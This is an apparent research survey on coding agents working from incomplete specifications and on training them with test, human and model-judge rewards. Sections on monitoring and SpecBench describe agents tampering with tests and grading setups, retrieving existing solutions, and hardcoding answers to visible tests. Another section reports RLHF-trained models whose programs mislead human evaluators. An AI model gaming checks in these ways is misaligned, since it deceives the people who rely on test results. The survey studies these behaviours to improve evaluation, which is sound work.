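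This feedback can help the agent fix at most three violated requirements per task, because each report concerns only one and the agent can't act on a report after its fourth and last submission. In 89% of the tasks, the first request leaves out at least four requirements. In most of the software tasks that Kimi K3 completed, it must therefore have met at least one requirement that nobody had pointed out.

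Across all 64 tasks, the eight strongest models met 37.0% to 58.7% of requirements in the next submission after the user reported a problem with them. They met at most 17.6% of the remaining requirements before such a report. For 40% of reported requirements, neither of the next two submissions contained a fix, even though the same model met 84% of these requirements when the specification stated them.

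These tasks are difficult partly because the user reports a symptom and the agent must infer the requirement behind it. In one task, the user reports that a program finished reading a network response without releasing the connection. The actual requirement is to close each response exactly once, whether reading finishes, fails or stops halfway. An agent can fix and test the reported case and still miss the other two.

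GPT-5.6 Sol did something similar in the nightly check. It met two of the five requirements at first and removed the duplicate records the owner had complained about. The next report described another symptom of the same faulty record-keeping. The agent checked its own interpretation of the rule, decided it was right and submitted unchanged code twice. GPT-5.6 Luna, a generally lower-scoring model from the same family, met one requirement at first and all five by its fourth submission.

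### Planning first

Many coding tools have a plan mode, in which the agent investigates and writes a plan before it edits anything. This could in principle make an agent look for missing requirements. Liu and colleagues tested a version in which the agent could read files, run experiments and question the owner, but couldn't change any code until it had written a plan.

The planning tool that Liu and colleagues tested didn't raise the success rate of any of the three models they tried. The share of requirements met fell from 68.8% to 55.3% for Kimi K3 and from 66.3% to 55.0% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. It rose from 41.6% to 45.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna, but that model's results also varied by a few points between repeated runs. Agents often stopped exploring too early and then carried out a plan that covered only part of the task. A better planning tool might still help, since Liu and colleagues tested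 only one simple design.

### One hundred failed attempts

To see where agents went wrong, Liu and colleagues audited 100 failures in the partial condition and assigned each a main cause:

- In 25, the agent made up its own rule in place of the one the project documents, and defended it across submissions.
- In 21, the agent ran a recorded case whose output showed the violation, but never fixed it.
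- In 11, it repaired the case that the user had reported but not the rule behind it.
- In 10, it followed the owner's mistaken belief although the project's records contradicted it.
- In 5, it never ran the experiment that would have revealed the requirement.
- In 4, a repair broke something that had worked.
- In 24, the session broke down, for instance because the agent kept repeating the same call.

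Four small models account for 14 of the 24 breakdowns. Among the eight stronger models, more than four-fifths of the failures come from the first five causes, which all involve mishandled evidence.

An agent that can't see the payment logs will probably miss the double charge, but giving agents more information may not be enough. In at least 21 of these failures, the agent had produced the relevant evidence itself and didn't act on it.

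### How far the results apply

TiGanEval is small, but its main result is too large to attribute to chance. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 33 of the 40 software tasks with the full specification (95% confidence interval about 68% to 91%) and on 7 with the partial one (about 9% to 32%).

There is more doubt about whether the tasks resemble real work. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 adapted them from existing tasks, and human experts then reviewed and repaired them. The procedure removes any text from the project that directly states a hidden requirement and leaves only indirect evidence. A real project might have a comment that states the requirement, which would make the task easier, or it might have no evidence at all.

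The condition that every requirement be recoverable from the project makes the grading fair, but it limits the test to gaps an agent can fill by investigating. In the SWE-chat sessions that Liu and colleagues examined, an agent could have inferred only about half of the later requirements. Trinh and colleagues use blockers whose answers can't be in the project, so the agent has to ask. A real request may contain both kinds of gap, and an agent has to work out whether to investigate or ask about each one, but neither benchmark's score would predict how well it does that.

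Liu and colleagues also told agents in the main condition that the owner's messages were evidence, not a specification, and that the owner might be wrong about causes. The shop owner wouldn't add such a warning to her request, and without it agents might look less carefully for missing requirements.

We also don't know how well people would do with the partial requests, because Liu and colleagues don't report any attempts by human developers to work from them. The high success rates in the full condition show that agents can build what the tests require. Assuming a perfect human score can be misleading, since METR's maintainers rejected a third of the human changes they reviewed.

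All these benchmarks use simulated users, and most checks of those users test consistency more than realism. Liu and colleagues regenerated 30 of their simulated user's messages five times each and found that 96% of the new versions conveyed exactly the information they should. In *ClarEval*, a rule-based user and a model judge agreed on 193 of 200 decisions about whether a question had hit its target. A real user may misunderstand a question, answer a different one or lose patience. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user may be more cooperative than a real one.

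The choice of models also limits the conclusions. The models in the Ambig-SWE experiments all date from 2025 or earlier, so those results may understate how often current agents ask clarifying questions. TiGanEval uses much newer models but none from the Claude or Gemini families. The models and tasks differ too much to rank the benchmarks by the size of the drop in performance or to read the results as a trend over time.

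### Undecided requirements

Experiments that compare full and partial specifications need the full one to grade against, so someone must settle every requirement before the agent starts, even those the simulated user doesn't know. Trinh and colleagues require each blocker to have a single unambiguous answer. Liu and colleagues require the evidence in the project to point to a unique behaviour. The shop's undecided message to customers would fail both conditions.

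A benchmark designer could choose a message in advance and hide it, but that would turn an undecided requirement into an unstated one. Some HiL-Bench tasks may already do this. In one, the agent has to handle part of a version number "appropriately", which it could do in several consistent ways. Perhaps nobody on the original project had a preference until a developer wrote the code, but the benchmark counts only the stored answer as correct.

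According to Liu and colleagues, two other benchmarks, DiscoverLLM and Interactive Task Alignment, come closer because the simulated user's intentions develop during the conversation. But the simulator has the requirements throughout, so the agent is still uncovering requirements that existed before the conversation.

The scoring can even penalize an agent for asking about an open choice. In HiL-Bench, a question about the message to customers would be marked irrelevant and lower the agent's precision, unless the message was one of the listed blockers. TiGanEval instructs its simulated owner not to invent preferences. If an agent asked her what customers should see, she would say she didn't know and ask it to find out from the project, which doesn't contain an answer either.

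## Training experiments with tests as the reward

To find out what an agent learns from tests, researchers train a model with test results as the reward and compare it with a version trained differently or not at all. Experiments that withhold requirements instead measure what an agent can do after training.

### What test rewards can achieve

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters, on 1,700 tasks. The agent changes an existing repository in 1,000 of these tasks and produces a result in a command-line environment in the other 700. Experts at Surge AI, the researchers' company, wrote the tasks. The specifications for the repository tasks list the requirements one by one, including edge cases, exact interfaces and what must stay unchanged.

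The reward is the share of the requested checks that an attempt passes, or zero if the attempt breaks any test of existing behaviour, even if it passes all the checks. For example, an attempt that passes 3 of 12 checks and breaks no existing tests gets a reward of 0.25.

Partial credit matters most on hard tasks. If each of eight attempts has a 10% chance of passing every test, all eight fail 43% of the time (0.9⁸), and a pass-or-fail reward then gives the policy nothing to learn from. With partial credit, training can still favour the attempts that came closest.

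Mehta and colleagues tested the model before and after training on six benchmarks from outside the training set:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% |

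The gains on SWE-Bench Pro and SWE-Marathon aren't statistically significant on their own, and the SWE-Marathon gain is only four more tasks solved. But the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance when results are pooled over the independent sets of tasks (p < 0.001). It also holds on benchmarks released after Surge AI collected its training tasks. Independent replication would still be useful, because the company that built the tasks also ran most of the evaluations.

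Before training, the model's median failed attempt on DeepSWE passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. On one task with 20 listed requirements, it built nearly all of the feature but failed 16 of 137 tests because it put two functions in the wrong place. After training, it put them where the specification said and passed every test. Mehta and colleagues mostly read attempts at tasks that the model solved only after training, so such examples illustrate the improvement but don't measure how common it was.

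### Checking the tasks before training

Few training sets use experts for every task. According to *SWE-RM* (2025), automated pipelines produce most of the training data for software agents without checking the quality of the unit tests, so the reward may be wrong. The Qwen team's pipeline confirms that a task's tests fail on the old code and pass on the accepted fix, but the team acknowledges in *The Verification Horizon* that this doesn't show the tests check what the instruction requires.

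One instruction in the team's examples is just "do-while loop", but the tests also cover operators that aren't in the instruction. Another refers the reader to comments in a private Slack channel. In a third task, the tests require a misspelled message, so an agent that spells it correctly fails.

To find such tasks, the Qwen team built a judge, an agent that can read the project, run commands and inspect the tests. It decides whether the instruction is clear enough to work from and whether the tests match it. The version that was best at judging whether the tests match is also given worked examples and the reference patch, and uses a majority vote for its final answer.

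The team compared these answers with labels from people. Precision below is the share of the judge's favourable verdicts that people agreed with, and recall is the share of the tasks people approved that the judge approved too:

| Verdict | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction is clear | 100% | 83.1% |
| The tests match the instruction | 75.9% | 87.2% |

People disagreed with about a quarter of the judge's "well matched" ratings. Matching is harder to assess because the judge has to work out from the code what the tests cover. The sample also seems small. The percentages fit a set in which people rated 77 instructions as clear and 47 sets of tests as well matched. If those are the real numbers, the 95% confidence interval for the 75.9% is about 65% to 87%.

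The Qwen team also had a model attempt each task in another collection several times. Defective tasks were much more common among those it never solved than among those it solved often. OpenAI's engineers had found something similar when they audited tasks that o3 kept failing. A laboratory that kept never-solved tasks as its hardest training material would therefore collect many defective ones.

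With a pass-or-fail reward, tasks that no attempt solves waste computing time but don't teach the policy anything wrong. Defective tasks that some attempts pass can do more harm. For example, if a test accepts only a misspelled message, training reinforces the misspelling.

Filtering out the tasks that the judge rejected seems to help. The Qwen team trained a model with and without the filter, and the filtered run did better on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-Bench Pro and about equally well on SWE-bench Verified. *The Verification Horizon* presents these results as training curves, so the size of the gains is hard to state.

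The filter discards badly specified tasks but doesn't fix them. Like the audits, it misses requirements that are in neither the instruction nor the tests.

### Monitoring how agents pass

An agent can pass a sound test without doing the work, for example by finding the accepted fix instead of writing one. To see how often this happens, the Qwen team reviewed the full record of a model's attempts at its training tasks. The model passed 60.0% of the time overall, but the rate varied with what it did along the way:

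| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Looking for information about the fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Altering tests or expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Altering the grading set-up | 8.3% | 41.5% |

The team had already closed several known leaks in these environments. Attempts that altered the tests or the grading setup passed less often than average, perhaps because those fixes worked, or because agents resort to tampering when stuck on a hard task.

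Retrieving an existing solution is rare, but it is the behaviour that training is most likely to spread. Training with the advantage formula reinforces whatever passing attempts have in common, and attempts that retrieved a solution passed about 12 percentage points more often than average. A comparison cited in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, suggests that reinforcement learning can have this effect. On a benchmark of exploits by agents that use tools, DeepSeek-V3 exploited a weakness in 0.6% of cases, and a sibling model tuned with reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%.

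In a second experiment, the Qwen team added a monitor to the training loop. It logs each attempt's commands, network use and edits, and compares them with a list of suspicious patterns. A match lowers the reward. Periodically, another agent searches recent attempts for new kinds of shortcut, and the team adds the recurring ones to the list.

The team trained a model with and without the monitor and tested both versions on SWE-bench Verified, Multilingual and Pro. An attempt counts as clean if it passes the tests without triggering the monitor. The last row adds the other two:

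| Average over the three benchmarks | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Clean passes | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passes with a detected shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The monitored model passed fewer tasks overall than the unmonitored model on each of the three benchmarks. A leaderboard based only on test results would have ranked the unmonitored model higher, even though about two-fifths of its successes involved a detected shortcut. The training curves also show that, without the monitor, the overall pass rate could stay high late in training while clean passes fell sharply.

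These numbers depend on the monitor because the Qwen team used it both to train the model and to define a clean pass. If the model learned a shortcut that isn't on the list, passes that used it would count as clean. A flagged pass counts as a failure even if the model could have solved the task without a shortcut, so the 40.22% may understate what the unmonitored model could do.

In a rough calculation from the published rates, 62% of attempts without the monitor triggered no alarm, and about 65% of those passed. With the monitor, 99% triggered no alarm, and about 61% of those passed. So the clean rate rose because far more attempts avoided the listed behaviour, not because such attempts succeeded more often. This doesn't prove that the model's programming ability stayed the same, because the unmonitored model may have used shortcuts mostly on hard tasks, in which case its unflagged attempts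 were at easier ones.

A better comparison would run both models where the shortcuts are impossible, with no network access and with tests that the agent can't alter, and count all passes. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends that researchers report how they decided what counts as an exploit and whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed. People who don't know which model made each attempt could also label a random sample, including attempts the monitor didn't flag, to estimate how many shortcuts it misses.

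Monitoring makes passing the tests stronger evidence that the agent did the work, but it doesn't make up for requirements the tests leave out.

### Features that work alone but not together

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how far agents can satisfy visible tests without meeting the whole specification. Its 30 tasks range from a parser with about 1,500 lines of code to an operating-system kernel with about 110,000. Each task has a full written specification and two sets of tests. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the agent can run them any number of times. The held-out tests check combinations of the same features, which the specification also covers. A reference program passes both sets.

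In this study, an agent repeatedly revised its program, and a search procedure chose which version to develop further, usually based on the visible score. Choosing programs by their test scores creates a pressure similar to that of reinforcement learning, but without training the model.

Zhao and colleagues define the gap as:

gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

Strong and weak models both scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests, but their scores on the held-out tests varied widely. Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.6, had an average gap of 43 to 48 points, depending on the search procedure.

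The gap grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size, according to the abstract. In the main text, the figure is about 27 and applies to the 90th percentile of the gap, the level that only one run in ten exceeds. At that rate, doubling a program's size raises the 90th percentile by about 8 points. No gap exceeded 21 points in programs under 10,000 lines, but some reached 100 in programs over 25,000. Size is a weak predictor of the gap, with an R² of 0.21. The largest tasks are also different kinds of program, such as compilers and kernels, so length alone may not be the cause.

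Tests that combine features find more faults because many requirements concern what one feature must pass to another. In the database task, agents often wrote separate code for joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering groups. Each piece passed its own tests. But a query that joined employees to departments and then grouped them by department failed, because the grouping code had no record of the columns the join had added. One such program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones.

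The number of feature combinations also grows much faster than the number of features. Four features form 6 pairs and 20 form 190, so a suite with a few tests per feature covers a smaller share of the possible failures as features are added.

The payment case has the same structure. One test might confirm that the shop can look up an earlier payment, and another that the module retries after a timeout. Both could pass even if the module never uses the lookup. To show whether the customer pays only once, a test would have to let a payment go through, lose the response and have the module retry.

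### Gaming or ordinary error

Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the pass rates on visible and held-out tests the "reward hacking gap" and say that a positive value reflects gaming. Some runs clearly fit that description. In the compiler task, one agent wrote a program that compiled nothing and returned stored answers to the visible tests. It passed 97% of those tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but the search procedure selected the fake one because its visible score was higher.

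But Zhao and colleagues report that such deliberate exploits are rare. The most common failure was code like the disconnected database features, which they say is not deliberate reward hacking.

Ordinary mistakes can produce a gap between pass rates on single-feature and multi-feature tests, even if the agent never sees the tests and so can't exploit them. Suppose each feature the agent writes behaves correctly in 95% of the situations that matter. A test of one feature then passes 95% of the time. If mistakes are independent, a test that needs four features passes 81% of the time (0.95⁴), which is 14 points lower.

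The comparison between models also suggests that error plays a large part. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if connecting features is difficult. Zhao and colleagues also found a gap of 14.5 points in a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision, without using SpecBench's tests. The compiler handled over 97% of the valid combined programs correctly, and most of its failures came from accepting invalid programs it should have rejected. Its developers had relied on a suite of more than 900 valid programs, which did not test whether the compiler rejected invalid ones. This is a good example of an incomplete test suite, but it is hard to describe as gaming.

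Other results suggest that optimising against visible tests sometimes makes things worse. More search steps did not close the gap, and in several settings the worst gaps grew. In an earlier version of the study, agents tried to speed up small pieces of code for graphics processors. The share of tasks with a faster piece exceeded the share with a faster complete program by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100.

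Zhao and colleagues also tried adding combined tests to the visible set. The gap for one database fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent probably had the ability but lacked a signal. The gap grew by 25 points for the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks. A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean the agent improved, because harder visible tests can also shrink the gap by lowering the visible score.

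The gap is therefore best read as a measure of how much the visible tests overstate the program's quality, whatever the cause. The disconnected database counts as reward hacking in the broad sense, even though no one intended it. The remedy still depends on the cause. A monitor like the Qwen team's might catch the stored answers but not the database code, which wouldn't look suspicious. *EvalSafetyGap* warns against combining such different mechanisms into one rate, so the Qwen team's 28.57% and SpecBench's gap shouldn't be compared directly.

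Researchers could separate gaming from error by having agents write the same programs from the specification alone, then comparing their held-out scores with those of agents that could see the tests. If the agents without the tests scored higher, optimising against the tests would be lowering held-out scores; if they scored lower, the visible tests would be helping despite the gap between visible and held-out scores.

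SpecBench also differs from the payment case because its specifications state what the program must do, and only the visible tests are incomplete. A careful agent can find the requirements missing from the tests by reading the specification, which isn't possible with the shop owner's one-sentence request.

### Does training on clear tasks help with unclear ones?

There is little direct evidence on whether training on complete specifications makes agents better or worse at handling incomplete ones. In the training run by Mehta and colleagues, skills carried over to new benchmarks, longer tasks and different tools. But neither their evaluations nor the Qwen team's experiments compare results on complete specifications with results on versions that deliberately omit requirements.

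There are arguments for either effect. After training, Kimi K2.7 Code more often tested what the task required instead of what it had already built, and it created its own checks when none existed. An agent with those habits might simulate a lost response and notice the second charge. But Mehta and colleagues write that the trained model treats the specification as a contract to be met in full. That approach works in their tasks because the specification lists what the checks will cover, and searching for further requirements brings no extra reward. Training also reduced the median number of steps on DeepSWE from 150 to 98, which could mean less wasted effort or less investigation.

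Testing the model before and after training, with both full and partial specifications, would show how much of the improvement carries over to incomplete tasks. Suppose training raised success from 60% to 80% with full specifications and from 30% to 36% with partial ones. The model would have improved at incomplete tasks, but its success rate on them would have fallen from 50% to 45% of its rate with full specifications. A benchmark with complete specifications would show only the 20-point gain.

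Existing results could give a first indication if the trained and untrained models were compared on only the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that the benchmark's maintainers faulted for unstated requirements. This would take almost no extra work, though an agent can pass some of these tasks by guessing correctly.

Training directly on incomplete tasks is more promising. Rajput and Vogelstein (2026), in *Pareto-Dominant Clarification*, used short programming problems whose descriptions had been made ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. A 7-billion-parameter model could ask a simulated user questions before it submitted code. The reward was the share of hidden tests the code passed, and training penalised the model for exceeding a set average number of questions.

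In the best run, the average share of tests passed rose from 0.690 to 0.778 on problems held back from training. The model asked almost the same number of questions as before, about 0.86 per problem, so it must have asked better questions, written better code or both. Rajput and Vogelstein couldn't tell which. With a limit of 0.75 questions per problem, the model still improved significantly while asking fewer questions than before, but with limits of 0.25 or zero it scored below its starting point. *Asking What Matters* (2026) similarly reports that a small trained model matched GPT-5 on software engineering tasks with 41% fewer questions.

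This small experiment shows that an ordinary test reward can teach a model to deal with missing information. The hidden tests still check the requirements missing from the descriptions, so attempts that recover the information pass more often. The training set had 303 examples derived from 64 problems. Every problem was defective, so the results don't show whether the model would also stop asking when a description is complete.

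The shop owner's request would give an agent the same incentive only if somebody had written a test that counts the charges. To train an agent on requirements that no test covers, a laboratory needs another source of reward.

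## Training experiments with human ratings, rubrics and model judges

People can spot problems in code that no test covers, so their judgements could be used to reward code for meeting requirements that the tests leave out. But training needs far more judgements than people can supply. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that paid reviewers at OpenAI took about 50 minutes per piece of code. At that speed, if a training recipe used 1,024 attempts per update, reviewing the attempts for one update would take over 850 hours. Laboratories therefore have people judge a sample and train a model to predict their verdicts, or they give a model a checklist and have it judge the code.

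### From comparisons to a reward

Raters often compare two answers to the same request instead of scoring each one separately, because their judgements are more consistent that way. The standard way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Answers with equal scores each win half the time, while an answer that leads by one point wins 73% of comparisons and one that leads by two points wins 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores predict the raters' choices as well as possible. The reward model can then score answers that nobody has rated.

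Suppose raters compare two retry modules for the shop. One resends the payment without checking whether it already went through, and the other is longer because it checks the payment records first. If 30% of raters realise that resending can charge customers twice and the other 70% prefer the shorter code, the best-fitting scores put the shorter module ahead by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points. More ratings from the same kind of people would only make the estimate of this lead more precise. The formula treats disagreement as noise around one common score, so it can't represent that the minority noticed a fault that the majority missed.

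Two common methods optimise against the finished reward model. Reinforcement learning trains the policy using the reward model's score in place of a test result. Best-of-*n* sampling leaves the policy unchanged, generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Both methods favour good answers, but also answers that the reward model overrates.

### Optimising a reward model too hard

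Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much this matters. Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy models on the labels, optimised GPT-3 policies against each proxy, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

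At first both scores rose. Later the gold score fell while the proxy score went on rising. Gao and colleagues described the gold score R as a function of *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from where they started:

- best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2, which means picking the best of about 148 answers. At d = 4, or about 24 million answers, the gain is zero. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted results for up to 60,000.

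Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Penalizing movement away from the starting policy worked much like stopping early. It didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from that policy, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

Random error alone wouldn't explain the fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a higher proxy score would still raise the gold score, but by a smaller amount. If the gold score and the noise had equal variances, each extra proxy point would add half a gold point on average. A decline requires another kind of noise or a different mechanism, such as errors that optimisation makes more common. The raters who prefer the shorter retry module make a systematic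 error of this sort.

### What later work changed

Some newer methods train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Using GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods also over-optimise, and that the reinforcement learning formula fits them. A quadratic curve in *d* fitted about as well, so the exact formula matters less than the rise and fall it describes.

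Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as:

√min(log M, K)

The reasoning starts with choosing the best of *m* answers. If their quality follows a normal distribution, the best one exceeds the average by about √(2 log m) standard deviations. M comparisons can rank only a limited number of answers, so they support only a limited gain. Letting the policy move beyond that limit gives it more room to exploit the proxy's errors but adds no information about what is good. Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow in line with log M.

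In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter model supplied between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted the peak gold scores well, though for the smallest proxy model plain log M fitted almost as well. Under both, the gain grows slowly as comparisons are added. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase it by only about 40%. Other work that Aouad and colleagues cite reduces over-optimisation by combining several reward models or by scoring uncertain answers pessimistically.

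These gold standards are all models, so the studies measure how well a proxy reproduces a model's judgments. They don't show what happens when the judge is a person who makes mistakes. Aouad and colleagues list human preferences and actual policy training among the things still to test.

### When people approve wrong programs

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) had human evaluators assess a model before and after reinforcement learning. The programming tasks came from APPS, a set of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 tests each. The model for these tasks was the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder, which is small and old by 2026 standards.

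Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they used a reward that imitated how evaluators checked programs, rather than the evaluators' actual approval. In a pilot, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. This reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as two evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

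Ten students with Python experience then judged programs for 250 problems. They had ten minutes per program, could write and run their own tests, and earned more for correct verdicts. The share of programs they approved was 14.3 percentage points higher after the model's training than before, though the share of correct programs had barely changed. Their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

A second task, answering questions about long texts, used reward models trained on real human judgements. Evaluators had three minutes per answer. The table shows how often evaluators approved outputs that were wrong:

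| Task | Training reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | The two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Questions about a text | Model of human verdicts on the same task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about a text | Model of users' choices between chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |

The programming evaluators were at least as careful the second time, spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. Nine of the ten made more errors, although with so few people the difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

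Wrong programs from the original model typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. In the cases Wen and colleagues describe, wrong programs from the trained model passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests. They were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. In one pair of wrong programs, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the full test suite and the trained model's passed only 26.8%, but the evaluator caught only the original model's error.

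Training can make a model's wrong programs more misleading even if the model has no intention to mislead. Rewarding programs that pass easy tests favours those whose errors appear only in harder cases, and a hurried evaluator is likely to miss the same cases. When Wen and colleagues trained the model on all the tests instead, more of its programs were correct and the wrong ones misled evaluators much less, so the problem was the weak reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

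The evaluators missed errors even though APPS problems come with complete specifications. Someone who judges the retry module without the payment logs has less information. But professional reviewers may know the project well and have more than ten minutes, so the numbers can't be applied to their work.

### Critics that help people review

One response to such errors is to have another model help reviewers. McAleese and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to write comments on problems in code. They needed known bugs, so they paid contractors to insert subtle errors into ChatGPT's answers and describe each one as if they had caught it in review. The contractors also had to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.

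Contractors then compared several critiques of the altered code. A reward model learned to predict their overall ratings, and reinforcement learning trained the critic against it. This procedure can go wrong, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but here the raters knew about at least one real bug and could check whether a critique mentioned it. On unaltered code, raters agreed less often and the resulting critics were worse.

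CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than paid reviewers with a median of five years' Python experience. On errors ChatGPT made by itself, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. The reviewers' main weakness was making fewer comments, and their second was knowing too little about particular libraries. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that some people could surely outperform the models.

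The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist. Longer critiques caught more real problems but also contained more false reports and trivial complaints. When reviewers started from the model's critique and could delete or add comments, they caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

This is a useful but incomplete reply to Wen and colleagues. The bugs used to train McAleese and colleagues' critic came mostly from people, while the errors in Wen and colleagues' experiment had survived selection against simple checks. Wen and colleagues ask researchers to test such assistance on misleading errors. The critic is also given only the request and the answer. It might warn about double charges because it has encountered the problem elsewhere, but the code doesn't show how often the shop's timed-out payments have gone through.

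### A critic that has to prove its point

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, deal with false reports by rewarding a critic only for problems that an independent check confirms. They argue that nobody can list every requirement for a complex program in advance, and that checking them all would take too long anyway. An output is correct only if it meets every requirement, so it is enough to find the one it is most likely to violate:

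correct on all requirements = minimum over requirements *c* of R(*c*)

R(*c*) is 1 if the output meets requirement *c* and 0 if it doesn't, so the minimum over all requirements is 0 if the output fails any of them. A critic model proposes one likely failure, such as an input that the program may mishandle, which replaces a search through all the requirements. A validator then checks whether the failure is real, for example by running the program on that input. If it is, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the model that wrote the program gets 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed. Both models can learn from the results, so the critic keeps looking for weaknesses that the writer still has.

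Wu and colleagues report that their method scored higher on average on programming benchmarks than two earlier methods, one with a learned reward model and one with rule-based rewards, while using 9% of the training data. The reduction in checking is clearer in their other task, writing short biographies. For eight-sentence biographies, their method reached a factual precision of 0.889 with 76,800 checks, while a method that checked every claim reached 0.867 with 438,949 checks. A method that relied on a learned reward model reached 0.723.

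The method depends on a validator that has access to the right answer. For the payment task, a critic could propose a test in which the first payment goes through but the response is lost. Running the test would show two charges, but the validator would still need a rule that two charges are wrong. An adversarial critic can therefore find violations nobody thought to test for, but only if someone has already defined what counts as a violation.

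### Rubrics for web pages

The quality of a web page depends partly on how it looks and responds to clicks, which is hard to express as a test. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team had language models grade 671 web development tasks with rubrics. The rubrics averaged 25.9 items each. Of these items, 37.7% concerned function, 19.0% content, and the rest visual quality, layout, ease of use and technical points. The models received the source code and screenshots of the finished page.

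Two judge models graded pages from eight policies. Their rankings of the policies were close to the human ranking, with Kendall correlations of 0.714 and 0.786. This means the judges put 24 and 25 of the 28 possible pairs of policies in the same order as people did. On single comparisons, however, the judges agreed with people only 34.2% to 41.4% of the time.

How bad this agreement rate is depends on how the team counted ties, which it doesn't explain alongside the result. Random guessing would agree a third of the time if wins, losses and ties were equally common. With no ties, it would agree half the time, which is more often than the judge did.

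Agreement can be strong on rankings but weak on single pages because errors average out over many comparisons. There were 15,698 comparisons, or about 560 for each pair of policies. If a judge favoured the better policy's page only 55% of the time and its errors were independent, it would still rank the better policy first about 99% of the time.

Training compares individual attempts at the same task, whereas a leaderboard needs only the overall ranking of models. Because the attempts come from one policy, they may be harder to tell apart than pages from eight different policies. Random errors in judging can average out over many updates, but training reinforces a consistent preference, such as one for longer code.

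When the team used judges of static code and screenshots as the reward, the policy learned to write more and more styling and script code, which raised its scores without matching improvements in the pages. The two judge models had ranked policies almost identically, but such agreement doesn't rule out a shared weakness.

### A judge that operates the page

The Qwen team then built an interactive judge. A planning model reads the request and a description of the page, then lists actions such as clicking a button or filling in a form. A program carries out these actions in a real browser and records what happens. A judge model scores images from the recording, together with the source code, against the rubric.

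In the training runs, this reward led to higher test scores than the static judges did, while code length stayed stable. The team attributes this to basing the reward on the page's behaviour rather than its source code. That explanation is plausible but slightly too strong, since the judge still receives the source code. A more accurate explanation may be that a long script for a menu stops earning credit when the recording shows that the menu doesn't open.

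Another experiment used the judge to select the best of four attempts for further training. The model's score rose from 78 to 84 on the team's own human evaluation, which is better evidence than a score from another model. But the experiment didn't compare these results with training on attempts selected by a static judge, so it doesn't show how much the interaction contributed.

The planner also chooses all its actions before the first one runs. This saves time and avoids some errors, but the judge can't investigate anything odd that appears halfway through. A checkout that charges twice might pass, because the customer's screen shows one successful payment and the second charge appears only in the payment records.

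### An evaluator for whole programs

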